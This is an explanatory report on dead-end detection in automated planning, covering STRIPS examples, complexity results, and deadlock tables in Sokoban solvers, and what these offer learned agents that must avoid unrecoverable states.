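# Dead-end detection in automated planning and what it offers learned agents that must avoid unrecoverable states

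## What is a dead end, and what does a detector promise?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A program that does this is called a planner, and a dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* (Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, 2016) gives a small example from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push blocks around a grid but not pull them. A block in the middle of a three-by-three grid must reach the square directly above it. Pushing the block up solves the puzzle, but pushing it in any other direction leaves it against a wall, where no later push can bring it to the target.

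Dead ends are common where resources run out or moves can't be undone. They mostly waste a planner's time, because it may search many states from which the goal can't be reached. They are worse for an agent that acts as it goes, such as a robot or a language model with access to software tools, because the agent can end up in one. A learned agent also usually lacks the complete written description of its world that a planner has. Whether planners' detection methods can help such an agent depends on what information each method requires and which mistakes it makes.

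### STRIPS and the truck problem

STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971, is the simplest language for describing a planning problem. Its basic unit is the fact, a statement such as "the truck is at A" that is either true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true, and all other facts are false. An action consists of three sets of facts: a precondition, an add list and a delete list. It is applicable in a state if the state contains the whole precondition. Applying it removes the facts on the delete list and then adds those on the add list, so applying action *a* in state *s* produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

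The goal is a set of facts too, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state. State *t* is reachable from state *s* if some sequence of applicable actions turns *s* into *t*. A plan is such a sequence that turns the start into a goal state. A dead end is a state from which no goal state is reachable. Some papers, including *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025), reserve the term for states that are also reachable from the start. The difference seldom matters, since a planner searching forward and an agent both encounter only states reachable from the start.

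*Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search* (Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2016) uses a small transport problem that is useful for trying out methods by hand. A truck starts at A with 2 units of fuel. Roads connect A to B and A to C, but not B to C, and each drive uses 1 unit. Package 1 is at B and must go to C. Package 2 is at C and must go to B. STRIPS has no numeric variables, so each fuel level is a separate fact.

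| Action | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y, with *z* units in the tank (*z* at least 1, road X–Y) | truck at X, fuel *z* | truck at Y, fuel *z* − 1 | truck at X, fuel *z* |
| Load package *i* at X | truck at X, package *i* at X | package *i* in truck | package *i* at X |
| Unload package *i* at X | truck at X, package *i* in truck | package *i* at X | package *i* in truck |

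For instance, driving from A to B at the start deletes "truck at A" and "fuel 2", adds "truck at B" and "fuel 1", and leaves the packages where they are.

No plan exists. To deliver package 1, the truck must be at B and later at C, and to deliver package 2, it must be at C and later at B. It must therefore visit B, C and B again, or C, B and C again. The first visit takes one drive from A, and each later visit takes two more, because the road between B and C runs through A. The truck needs at least 5 drives but has fuel for only 2, so the start is already a dead end.

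Listing every reachable state gives the same answer. The 14 facts allow 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 sets, but only 144 describe a possible arrangement of truck, fuel and packages. The rest are impossible, such as those that put the truck in two places at once. Only 10 states are reachable from the start, and none is a goal state. Those 10 form a trap, a set of states that no action leads out of. Listing the states takes a minute for a problem this size, but it quickly becomes impractical as trucks and packages are added, so planners look for shortcuts.

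### Irreversible actions and unrecoverable states

An irreversible action is one that no later actions can undo. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines a strict form of reversibility. An action is uniformly reversible over a set of states if one fixed sequence of further actions restores the original state, whichever state in the set the action was applied in. Loading a package is uniformly reversible because unloading it in the same place restores the original state. Driving is not, because the truck can return to A but no action restores the fuel it used.

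An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. If the truck has 5 units instead of 2, the problem has solutions, and all of them start with an irreversible drive. Some irreversible changes are themselves the goal. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee. But any action that leads from a solvable state into a dead end must be irreversible, since otherwise the agent could go back and follow the plan it had before.

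If the truck with 5 units drives to B and straight back without loading anything, it has 3 units left. The deliveries still take 5 drives, so the truck is in a dead end, even though it is back where it started and can still take plenty of actions.

An unrecoverable state is one from which the agent cannot return to some specified condition, whatever its current goal. The idea comes from work on exploration by learning agents. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) illustrate it with a skier who avoids a valley that has no lift back up. Their technical example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Because their setting involves chance, they count a way of exploring as safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision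 Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a related notion, of states from which an agent can return to a given set of states by a route that is itself safe.

Suppose the named condition is "the truck is at A". The truck with 5 units of fuel finishes its plan at B or C with an empty tank. It has reached its goal, so it is not in a dead end, but its state is unrecoverable because it can never return to A. A truck at A with an empty tank and two undelivered packages is in a dead end because it cannot deliver them, though its state still counts as recoverable because the truck is already at A.

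However, if the named condition replaces the goal, the unrecoverable states of the original problem are exactly the dead ends of the new one. In principle, any method that detects dead ends therefore also detects unrecoverable states, provided somebody has written the condition as a set of facts. This requirement is demanding for an agent whose tasks change from day to day, and measures of reversibility are one attempt to avoid it.

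### Four kinds of problem

Dead ends affect a planner differently depending partly on its heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A heuristic can also return infinity, which usually means that the goal is unreachable from that state. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) uses the same convention for heuristics that a language model writes as Python code.

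In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2011, first published in 2005), Hoffmann sorted problems into four classes by their dead ends. He then proved which class each of 30 benchmark domains belongs to. A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of action.

- Undirected problems have a one-step way back from every step. Ten domains are of this kind, including the Towers of Hanoi and Logistics, a delivery domain without fuel.
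- Harmless problems have some one-way steps but no dead ends. Ten more domains belong here. One is Tireworld, where an action inflates a wheel and no action lets the air out again. Neither the goal nor any other action needs a flat wheel, so nothing is lost.
- Recognised problems do have dead ends, and the heuristic returns infinity for every one of them. There are four such domains. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and report to a lander, each soil sample is available only once. If a rover that cannot get to the lander picks it up, the data never arrive, and the heuristic catches this.
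- Unrecognised problems have at least one dead end to which the heuristic assigns a finite distance. The remaining six domains are here, among them the card game Freecell and Mystery, a transport domain with fuel that nobody can replenish.

Hoffmann's heuristic measures distance in a simplified problem whose actions delete nothing. Fuel never runs down in that version, and a truck that has burnt too much of it still seems to have a route. The truck problem with 5 units is unrecognised for this reason: after the wasted trip to B and back, the heuristic returns an ordinary finite number. (With 2 units the problem falls outside the scheme, because Hoffmann considers only problems that have a solution.)

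Whether a problem is undirected or harmless depends only on the problem. Whether its dead ends are recognised also depends on the heuristic, so a better heuristic could move a domain from unrecognised to recognised. For all six unrecognised domains, Hoffmann constructed problems with arbitrarily long paths on which every state is a dead end and the heuristic never returns infinity, so a planner can stray arbitrarily far without detecting the dead end. FF, a leading planner of the time, often ran into such states in the larger Freecell deals.

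Twenty of the 30 domains have no dead ends. That share is probably a poor guide to how common dead ends are elsewhere. The collection covers the first four international planning competitions, which mainly tested how well planners find plans, and it was not sampled from the tasks that robots or software agents face.

### The detector and its two errors

In Steinmetz and Hoffmann's definition, a dead-end detector is a function that assigns each state either infinity, for "dead end", or 0, for "don't know", and it must be fast enough to run on state after state during a search. It has no value for "solvable" and does not estimate the distance to the goal.

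A dead-end detector can raise a false alarm, by flagging a solvable state as a dead end, or it can miss a dead end, by failing to flag it. A sound detector never raises a false alarm, but it may miss any number of dead ends.

Two simple rules for the truck show the difference. The first flags a state if the truck is at A with an empty tank and some package is not yet at its destination. This rule is sound, since both destinations are a drive away from A, but it misses the dead end at the start of the 2-unit problem. The second flags every state with fewer than 5 units of fuel, because the job takes 5 drives. It correctly flags the start of the 2-unit problem, but it also flags the state after the first drive in the 5-unit problem, where the remaining 4 units are enough to finish the job.

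A detector is perfect if it is sound and misses no dead ends. Steinmetz and Hoffmann point out that getting one amounts to solving the planning problem itself, because applying it to the initial state settles whether a plan exists. Perfect detection can be easier in particular domains. In *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp (2021) describe the Spanner domain, where an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up single-use spanners on the way and has to tighten nuts at the far end. Counting is a perfect detector there, because a state is a dead end exactly when the agent carries or can still pick up fewer unused spanners than there are loose nuts.

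The word "safe" causes confusion in this literature because, unlike "sound", it has several meanings. Ståhlberg and colleagues call a detector safe if it gives no false alarms. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues build warning systems for drivers and robots, and call a system safe if it has few misses. Bonet and Geffner call an agent's policy safe if it never reaches a dead end.

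### Why a planner and an agent need opposite guarantees

A planner uses a detector to prune its search, discarding every flagged state without exploring the states reachable from it, so a false alarm can remove the only solution. In the 5-unit truck problem, a planner using the fewer-than-5-units rule discards both states that the first drive can lead to, has nothing left to search, and wrongly reports that no plan exists, with nothing in the search to reveal the error.

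When a detector misses a dead end, the planner loses only time. The loss can be enormous on a large problem, but the answer is still right. Steinmetz and Hoffmann begin the 2-unit problem with a sound detector that in effect ignores fuel consumption. It returns "don't know" for the start and for both states after the first drive, and flags a state only once the truck is back at A with an empty tank. A plain search with this detector expands five states, discards three more, and correctly reports that no plan exists.

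For an agent in the world, unlike a planner, a missed dead end is worse than a false alarm, because the agent cannot discard a bad state and resume from an earlier one. Luo and colleagues observe that an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience, while a missing one can be catastrophic. Their guarantee therefore limits misses. The system must give a warning in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the situations that turn out to be unsafe, where ε is small, such as 0.02. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which concerns autonomous systems that run on deep learning, likewise treats classifying an unsafe state as safe as the most dangerous error a safety monitor can make.

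The agent can tolerate only so many false alarms. A system that always warns meets Luo and colleagues' requirement for every ε but, as they note, is useless. A truck that obeyed it would stay at A for ever with a full tank. A low false-alarm rate is therefore still worth having, though it matters less than meeting the requirement.

Most planning research has gone into sound detectors, which give planners the guarantee they need, that every state flagged as a dead end is one. An agent that borrows a sound detector can trust its alarms, but "don't know" covers every solvable state as well as every missed dead end. A detector that returned "don't know" for every state would still be sound. Suppose the agent drives the 5-unit truck and checks each move with the detector that ignores fuel consumption. If it drives to B and comes back without cargo, it can no longer reach the goal. The detector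 still returns "don't know" and raises its first alarm three drives later, when the tank is dry. The agent can't avoid this problem by treating "don't know" as an alarm, because it would then refuse every solvable state too.

To know that a state is not a dead end, the agent needs a route from that state to the goal. Failing that, it can look for a route to a state it has good reason to trust. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) takes this second approach for agents that must choose their next move before they have found a complete plan. The paper notes that an agent with a detector may still run into dead ends unless the detector is perfect. Its agents therefore prefer moves after which they already know a way to a state that the user has marked as safe. In a simulated car race, the safe states are those in which the car is standing still.

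## How hard is it to tell whether a state is a dead end?

Nobody has found a fast method that identifies every dead end in every STRIPS problem, and complexity theory gives good reason to think that none exists. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the length of its description. A cost is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as *n*³. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while the exponential 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>, so theorists use polynomial time as a rough standard for "fast". They sort yes-or-no questions into classes:

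- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, meaning one of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): does Facebook have 300 users who are all friends with each other? Finding such a group is hard, but checking a list of 300 names is easy.
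- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

NP includes all of P. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a program can try every possible short proof one at a time, reusing the same memory. A question is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a program can translate every other PSPACE question into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete question would therefore give a fast method for every question in PSPACE.

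### Why plan existence is PSPACE-complete

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. The first half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough to decide this.

With *n* facts there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, since cutting out the loop would shorten it, so it has fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. For *n* = 100 that could still mean 10<sup>30</sup> steps, far too many to write down. But a program can find out whether such a plan exists without storing it, by repeatedly halving the path:

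1. To decide whether state *t* is reachable from state *s* in at most *N* steps, go through every possible state *m* as a midpoint.
2. For each *m*, ask whether *m* is reachable from *s* in at most *N*/2 steps and *t* from *m* in at most *N*/2.
3. Answer both questions by the same method. Once *N* is 1, check directly whether the two states are identical or a single action leads from one to the other.

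In the truck problem with 5 units of fuel, the shortest plan has nine steps: five drives, two loads and two unloads. One midpoint that works is the state after four steps, with five remaining, where the truck is at C with 2 units of fuel and package 1 on board.

For *n* = 100, the program halves the path 100 times. At each level it stores only a start, a midpoint and an end, each of which takes 100 bits, for a total of 30,000 bits, or less than 4 kilobytes. If there are several goal states, it tries them one after another. However, the running time is impractically long. Each level may try 2<sup>100</sup> midpoints and check both halves of the path for each, which can add up to about 10<sup>3040</sup> direct checks.

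The second half of the proof shows that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE. Bylander translated a Turing machine into STRIPS. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and its next move depends only on the symbol it reads and its internal state. In the translation, facts record the symbol on each square of the tape, the position of the head and the internal state. Each move takes three actions. The first combines the position, internal state and symbol into a single fact, the second replaces the symbol, and the third moves the head. If the machine stops with the answer "yes", a last action adds the fact "accept", which is the goal.

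A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A machine that uses polynomially many tape squares can be translated into polynomially many facts and actions, so the translation covers every problem in PSPACE. No action needs more than two preconditions and two effects. The machine's rules determine each move, so the planner has no real choice, but the problem is still hard because the path can be so long.

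### Dead ends are as hard as plans

A program that decides whether a plan exists from a state can also decide whether that state is a dead end by swapping "yes" and "no" at the end, which takes no extra memory. The same swap works for every question in PSPACE, so detecting all dead ends is PSPACE-complete too. Nobody knows whether it works for NP. For example, a list of names is a short proof that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, but there is no obvious short proof that no such group exists.

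Steinmetz and Hoffmann noted that a perfect detector settles whether a plan exists. It can also help to find one. Avoiding dead ends isn't enough to reach the goal, because a truck could load and unload package 1 forever without entering a dead end. But if the problem includes a budget that falls by one with every action, a state is a dead end whenever the remaining budget is too small to reach the goal. From any other non-goal state, at least one action leads to a state that is not a dead end. An agent that uses the detector to pick such an action at every step must reach the goal by the time the budget runs out.

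### Why some dead ends probably have no short proof

The ten-state trap in the 2-unit truck problem is a short, easily checked proof that its starting state is a dead end. But for a problem with 100 facts, such a proof could require a set of 10<sup>30</sup> states. *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) developed two more compact kinds of proof and showed that every unsolvable problem has a proof of each kind, though even these can be exponentially long.

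A better proof format probably can't fix this. If every dead end had a short proof in some format, the question "is this state a dead end?" would be in NP, by the definition of NP. Since a program can translate every PSPACE question into this one, NP would then equal PSPACE. So unless NP = PSPACE, some dead ends have no short proof in any format. The same argument applies to solvable states, because plan existence is also PSPACE-complete. A plan proves that a state is solvable, but some plans are exponentially long, and unless NP = PSPACE, some solvable states have no short proof of any kind.

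Most theorists expect NP and PSPACE to differ, and the question appears to be still open in early December 2026, although AI systems settled several old problems in complexity theory that autumn. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof in October that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, requires time exponential in its number of variables. Many other hardness results depended on the hypothesis, but Bylander's theorem does not, because its proof translates one problem into another without using an unproved assumption.

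In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes such as NP and PSPACE.

P ≠ NP is unproved too. A proof would imply P ≠ PSPACE, ruling out a perfect polynomial-time detector, but it would not settle whether every dead end has a short proof. Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a human or a machine. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post about the November results, wrote that a proof now feels close.

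### Richer problems are harder still

Problems that theorists didn't invent can also be hard. Joseph Culberson's *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) proved that deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle can be solved is as hard as STRIPS planning in general.

Planners usually receive actions with variables, such as "drive from X to Y", rather than a separate action for each pair of towns. *Complexity, Decidability and Undecidability Results for Domain-Independent Planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) shows that deciding whether a plan exists can then require exponential memory, because a short description with many variables can stand for exponentially many facts. If the action descriptions are fixed and only the objects and the goal change, as in the truck domain, the problem stays in PSPACE.

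When actions can have several outcomes, the usual question is whether the agent has a strategy that succeeds despite this. *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) showed that answering it can take exponential time even if the agent always sees the current state. If the agent sees only part of the state, *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) showed that the time can be doubly exponential, growing like 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> for a problem of size *n*. These limits don't depend on an unproven assumption, because theorists have proved that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time.

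Some questions are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. Helmert (2002), in *Decidability and Undecidability Results for Planning with Numerical State Variables*, proved that planning with unlimited numbers is undecidable. Two counters that actions can raise, lower and test for zero are enough to imitate any computer program. A fuel tank that only empties doesn't cause this problem, because it has finitely many levels. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that planning with chance and partial observation is undecidable when the agent has unlimited time and must reach the goal with at least a given probability.

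The results about chance and hidden information concern strategies that succeed reliably. Finding out whether the goal can be reached at all, given enough luck, is easier. A program can treat each possible outcome as a separate action that the planner can choose, which turns the problem back into ordinary STRIPS planning.

### Many problems are much easier than the worst case

A PSPACE-complete problem can have many easy instances, and Bylander identified some restrictions that make planning easy. Suppose no action deletes facts and preconditions only require facts to be true. Facts then only accumulate, so a program can apply every available action until nothing new appears and then check for the goal, all in polynomial time. Planners use this by ignoring delete lists. If preconditions can also require facts to be false, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete even without deletions,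 because adding one fact may block an action that the plan needs later.

Planning is also easy if each action changes only one fact and no precondition requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, in which the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, meets both conditions. One can always solve it by unstacking everything and then building the required stacks from the table up. Restrictions this tight exclude most practical problems, and limiting actions to one effect each without restricting their preconditions leaves planning PSPACE-complete.

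Another reason problems like the truck's are easier than the general case is that nobody can refill the tank. A plan can't contain more drives than there are units of fuel, and between two drives there is never any point in loading or unloading the same package twice. Every solvable state therefore has a short plan, which puts plan existence in NP. The same holds for other tasks in which every important step uses up some of a limited resource. Proving that a state is a dead end can still be hard. With three towns it's enough to count drives, but on a large map, finding the smallest number of drives is a routing problem much like the travelling salesman problem.

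Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that existing tools can solve or closely approximate many practical cases of the travelling salesman problem and other NP-complete problems. He treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. Some domains, such as Spanner with its counting rule, don't need such tools. In 1994, Bylander expected research to move towards special-purpose problems like this, each with its own methods.

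### What this means for an agent

An agent needs only a route it can trust, so it doesn't have to determine whether every state is a dead end. Checking the nine-step plan for the 5-unit truck against an action model takes time roughly proportional to the plan's length, however hard the general problem is. Moldovan and Abbeel made a similar compromise. Finding the best safe way to explore is NP-hard, so they used a method that finds a safe way that may not be the best.

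The limits do apply away from known routes. A neural network that classifies states quickly is a fast program, so unless P = PSPACE, no amount of training can make it right about every state of every STRIPS problem. A simulator doesn't remove the limit either, since Bylander notes that the results are the same whether the actions are written out or given only as a function that returns the next state. The theorem assumes that the planner knows the initial state and every action, and that effects are predictable. An agent that has to learn how its actions work faces that difficulty in addition to the one Bylander analysed.

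A cautious agent could refuse to enter any state without a short proof that the goal remains reachable. If its action model is correct, it will never enter a dead end. But unless NP = PSPACE, in some problems it will also reject states from which it could have reached the goal.

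## How do Sokoban programs use tables of deadlocks?

Sokoban is as hard as STRIPS planning in general, yet programs recognise many of its dead ends with a single table lookup. This works because a few stones in a small part of the board are often enough to make the puzzle unsolvable.

### Pushing without pulling

In Sokoban, the player moves through a walled maze and must push every stone onto a goal square. There are as many goals as stones, and any stone may go on any goal. The player can push a stone only if they can reach the square directly behind it and the square in front holds neither a wall nor another stone (Froleyks, 2016, *Using an Algorithm Portfolio to Solve Sokoban*). So a stone can move along a row or column only if the squares on both sides of it are free, one for the player and one for the stone.

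Sokoban has dead ends because some pushes can't be undone. To reverse a push, the player has to get to the other side of the stone and push it back, and a wall or another stone may be in the way. In Rubik's Cube and sliding-tile puzzles, every move can be reversed, so no position is a dead end.

Sokoban programmers call the group of stones that causes a dead end a deadlock. Sometimes the player's position is part of it too. Here are three small ones, where # is a wall, $ is a stone and none of the squares is a goal:

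```
Corner       Along a wall      Block of four

#####          ######
#$               $$                $$
#                                  $$
```

The stone in the corner has walls above it and to its left. A vertical push needs free squares above and below the stone, and a horizontal push needs free squares to its left and right, so neither is possible.

The two stones along the wall cannot be pushed vertically because the wall is in the way, or horizontally because each blocks the other. If either stone were removed, the other could be pushed along the wall.

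In a two-by-two block of stones, each stone has one neighbour beside it and another above or below it, so none can move, even in the middle of an open room.

Frozen stones do not by themselves cause a deadlock if they are all on goals. But a stone frozen on a goal can still prevent another stone from reaching a goal, according to the website of the Sokoban program JSoko.

### Dead squares

The simplest table lists the dead squares, from which a stone could not reach any goal even if it were the only stone on the board. A program can find them by playing backwards. It puts a stone on a goal, pulls it away in every possible direction, and marks each square the stone can reach. To pull a stone, the player stands next to it and steps back, so the two squares in a row on that side of the stone must be free. Once the program has done this for every goal, any unmarked square is dead.

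Take the three-by-three puzzle from the start of this report, with its goal in the middle of the top row. The dead squares are marked x:

```
#####
#x.x#
#x x#
#xxx#
#####
```

The player can pull the stone down from the goal to the centre by stepping back to the bottom row. Every other pull would require stepping back into a wall, so seven of the nine squares are dead. A stone halfway down the left wall can still move, but only into a corner.

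A program needs to make this list only once per maze, because walls and goals never move. Junghanns and Schaeffer found in *Sokoban* (2001) that ruling out pushes onto dead squares removed about 20% of the legal pushes in a typical position.

### Rolling Stone's table

Junghanns and Schaeffer's program, Rolling Stone, also has a table of deadlocks that involve several stones. They built it in advance by going through the possible arrangements of walls and stones in a region of four by five squares and using a search to decide whether each was a deadlock. If each square can be a wall, a stone or empty, there are 3<sup>20</sup> arrangements, or about 3.5 billion. Another row of five squares would multiply that by 243, so such tables can only cover small regions.

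A program can convert the arrangement into a number and use it as the index of the answer in the table. Before each push, Rolling Stone checks whether the push would create an arrangement that the table lists as a deadlock. If so, it rejects the push.

The table covers only 20 squares, but a match can prove that the whole board is a dead end. Suppose a puzzle has a solution, and a few stones are removed. The player can still walk the same route, stepping through squares where the missing stones would have been, and the remaining stones reach their goals as before. So if a few stones can't all reach goals when they are alone on the board, adding the other stones won't help.

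The search that builds the table covers only the region, so to avoid false alarms it must use the most favorable assumptions about the rest of the board. The player can reach any open square on the region's edge, and a stone counts as delivered once it leaves the region. If the stones are stuck even under these assumptions, they are stuck on every board that contains the same pattern. Goals inside the region need separate treatment, because a stone that can reach one doesn't have to leave. With these precautions the table is a sound detector, though it misses every deadlock that doesn't fit inside the region.

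The table removed almost another 20% of the pushes, a saving that compounds with every step of the search. The best known solution to the first puzzle in the test set takes 97 pushes, and over that many steps the table would in theory shrink the search by a factor of about 2.5 billion. The measured savings were smaller and varied widely between puzzles. On puzzle 2, the search fell from more than 20 million positions to about 640,000, but on puzzle 6 it fell only from 12.1 million to 10.3 million.

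### Pattern search

Larger deadlocks are too numerous to list in advance, so Rolling Stone looks for them while it is solving a puzzle. If a push has just created a deadlock, the stone that moved must be part of it. The program therefore starts with that stone and adds others only when they seem to matter:

1. It copies the maze without any stones, puts in the stone that has just moved, and looks for a solution.
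2. If it finds one, it compares the solution with the real board. Another stone may be standing on a square that the first stone has to cross, or on one that the player has to walk through.
3. It adds that stone to the copy and searches again.
4. If the copy has no solution, the stones in it form a deadlock. If a solution conflicts with none of the other stones, the program stops without having found one.

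In Junghanns and Schaeffer's worked example, the first solution runs into a second stone. The next solution avoids that stone, but a third blocks the player's route. When a fourth stone is added, the search finds no solution.

The program then removes each stone in turn and checks whether the others are still stuck. In the example, the second stone is unnecessary, which leaves a deadlock of three. Smaller patterns are more useful because they match more positions. Rolling Stone saves the pattern and rejects any later position that contains it. If a pattern search reaches its effort limit before finding an answer, the program doesn't record a deadlock, so stopping early can't produce a false one.

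Pattern searches examine many positions of their own, sometimes more than they save. On puzzle 78, they increased the total from 465 positions to 4,451. On puzzle 53, the program had failed after 20 million positions without pattern search, but with it the program needed only 22,310, all but 159 of them in the pattern searches.

### What the deadlock table contributed

The usual test for Sokoban programs is XSokoban, a set of 90 puzzles. Junghanns and Schaeffer solved 10 of them in their first attempt, using standard search techniques. Adding knowledge about Sokoban raised this to 47 and later to 57. General planners of the time were much weaker. Blackbox, a winner of the 1998 planning competition, took 90 seconds to solve a simple puzzle with two stones, while Junghanns and Schaeffer's program, Rolling Stone, solved the first XSokoban puzzle, which has six stones, in less than a second.

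Junghanns and Schaeffer measured each technique's contribution by adding the techniques one at a time, with a limit of 20 million positions per puzzle. They also took a version that solved 53 puzzles and switched off one technique at a time. The slide *Turn one enhancement off*, from a 1999 talk about the program, gives the results of this second experiment.

| Technique | What it does | Puzzles solved once added | Puzzles lost when switched off |
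|---|---|---|---|
| Transposition table | Recognises positions it has already searched | 5 | 18 |
| Move ordering | Tries promising pushes first | 4 | 1 |
| Deadlock table | Skips pushes that create small deadlocks | 5 | 1 |
| Tunnel macros | Treats a push through a tunnel as one move | 6 | 2 |
| Goal macros | Sends a stone from the entrance of the goal area straight to a goal | 17 | 32 |
| Goal cuts | Drops other options when a stone can go straight to a goal | 24 | 0 |
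| Pattern search | Finds larger deadlocks and improves distance estimates | 48 | 21 |
| Relevance cuts | Skips pushes unrelated to recent ones | 50 | 4 |
| Overestimation | Raises distance estimates where saved patterns match | 54 | 3 |
| Random restarts | Starts again with pushes in a different order | 57 | not tested |

The deadlock table made a difference of one solved puzzle in each experiment. That probably understates its value, because the table also shortened searches, and pattern search can find many of the same deadlocks when the table is off. Pattern search clearly mattered more. It doubled the number of puzzles solved, although some of that gain came from better distance estimates rather than from detecting deadlocks.

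Switching off goal macros made the largest difference, but these macros are not sound. They assume that a stone never has to leave the goal area, and puzzle 50 can be solved only by pushing stones through that area. Junghanns and Schaeffer accepted the risk of missing such solutions because the macros made so many other puzzles solvable.

### Tables for a single maze

Cazenave and Jouandeau, in *Towards deadlock free Sokoban* (2010), built a separate table for each maze. Their table can include deadlocks whose stones are far apart, because it isn't restricted to a small region. It starts with simple cases, such as stones in corners, and grows backwards from them:

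1. The program goes through every way of placing up to four stones in the maze. If every available push leads to a known deadlock, or no push is available, it adds the position to the table.
2. It steps back one push from each new deadlock and applies the same test to the earlier position, repeating this until it finds nothing new.
3. For five or more stones there are too many placements to try. The program considers only positions from which one push leads to a smaller deadlock that it already knows, and then steps back from those as before.

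On puzzle 13, the shortcut in the third step reduced the time for five stones from 40 minutes to 10 seconds, but it misses some deadlocks, including a few in which no push is possible at all. The basic test also misses deadlocks in which stones can be pushed back and forth forever. Each of these positions has a push to another that isn't in the table yet, so the program never adds any of them. The simplest example is a stone that can be pushed along a wall but never away from it, which Cazenave and Jouandeau cover with a separate rule.

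Each entry records the positions of the stones and the player, since the same stones may be a deadlock only when the player is on one side of them. The program stores the entries as trees. It looks up one stone, then a second that occurs with it in some deadlock, and so on, abandoning a branch as soon as the board lacks the next stone.

Cazenave and Jouandeau tested the tables with a greedy search, which always continues from the position where the stones seem closest to the goals. This search easily gets stuck among dead ends that look promising. It solved 1 of 25 XSokoban puzzles within a million positions using only the simple deadlocks, and 23 using the full tables. At least two of the 23 solutions are invalid because the program removes stones as soon as they enter the goal area, without accounting for how they fit together there.

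Puzzle 13 shows how much the size of the deadlocks can matter. With deadlocks of up to seven stones, the search failed after a million positions. With deadlocks of up to eight, which took about 14 minutes to compute, it solved the puzzle after 1,414. Computing deadlocks of up to 12 stones took almost 45 more hours and reduced the number of positions only to 1,371.

### Later programs

*The FESS Algorithm* (Shoham and Schaeffer, 2020) describes Festival, the first program to solve all 90 puzzles. It took 229 seconds for the whole set. Its main advance was in how it chooses which positions to explore. Festival measures progress in four ways, including how many stones are on goals in a planned order and how many separate areas the stones divide the maze into. It discards a position only after proving that it is a dead end. Dead ends it has not proved may look good for a while, but they stop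 producing progress, and the search gradually turns to other positions.

Meger's page of solver statistics, *XSokoban* (2025), lists four published programs that could solve all 90 puzzles by March 2025. One of them, Curry, had 24 hours per puzzle instead of the usual 10 minutes. Meger now considers the set too easy to be a useful benchmark. No program could solve every puzzle in a more varied collection, and many medium-sized puzzles were still too hard for existing programs.

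### What the tables depend on

A deadlock table is reliable only if the game's rules make the listed patterns permanent. If players could pull stones, they could drag one out of a corner, and the table would wrongly mark some positions as deadlocks. The same would happen if somebody else could remove a wall or lift a stone out of the maze. Rolling Stone can reuse one table in every maze because nothing that happens elsewhere on the board can free the stones in a listed pattern. To use such a table in its own environment, an agent would need to know that the dead ends there are just as permanent, and to see every part of the pattern.

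Small tables also miss dead ends that depend on the board as a whole. In this maze, a dot is a goal and @ is the player, who has just pushed the right-hand stone up against the wall:

```
##############
# $    .   $ #
#          @ #
#        .   #
#            #
##############
```

Both stones are now against the top wall and can only slide along it. Either could reach the only goal in that row, but the other stone would then have no goal it could reach. The puzzle was solvable before the last push, because the player could have taken the right-hand stone to the lower goal.

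The stones are nine columns apart, so no four-by-five region contains both, and each looks harmless on its own. Rolling Stone's pattern search would also miss this deadlock, because it would start with the right-hand stone, find a clear route to the upper goal, and stop without examining the left-hand stone.

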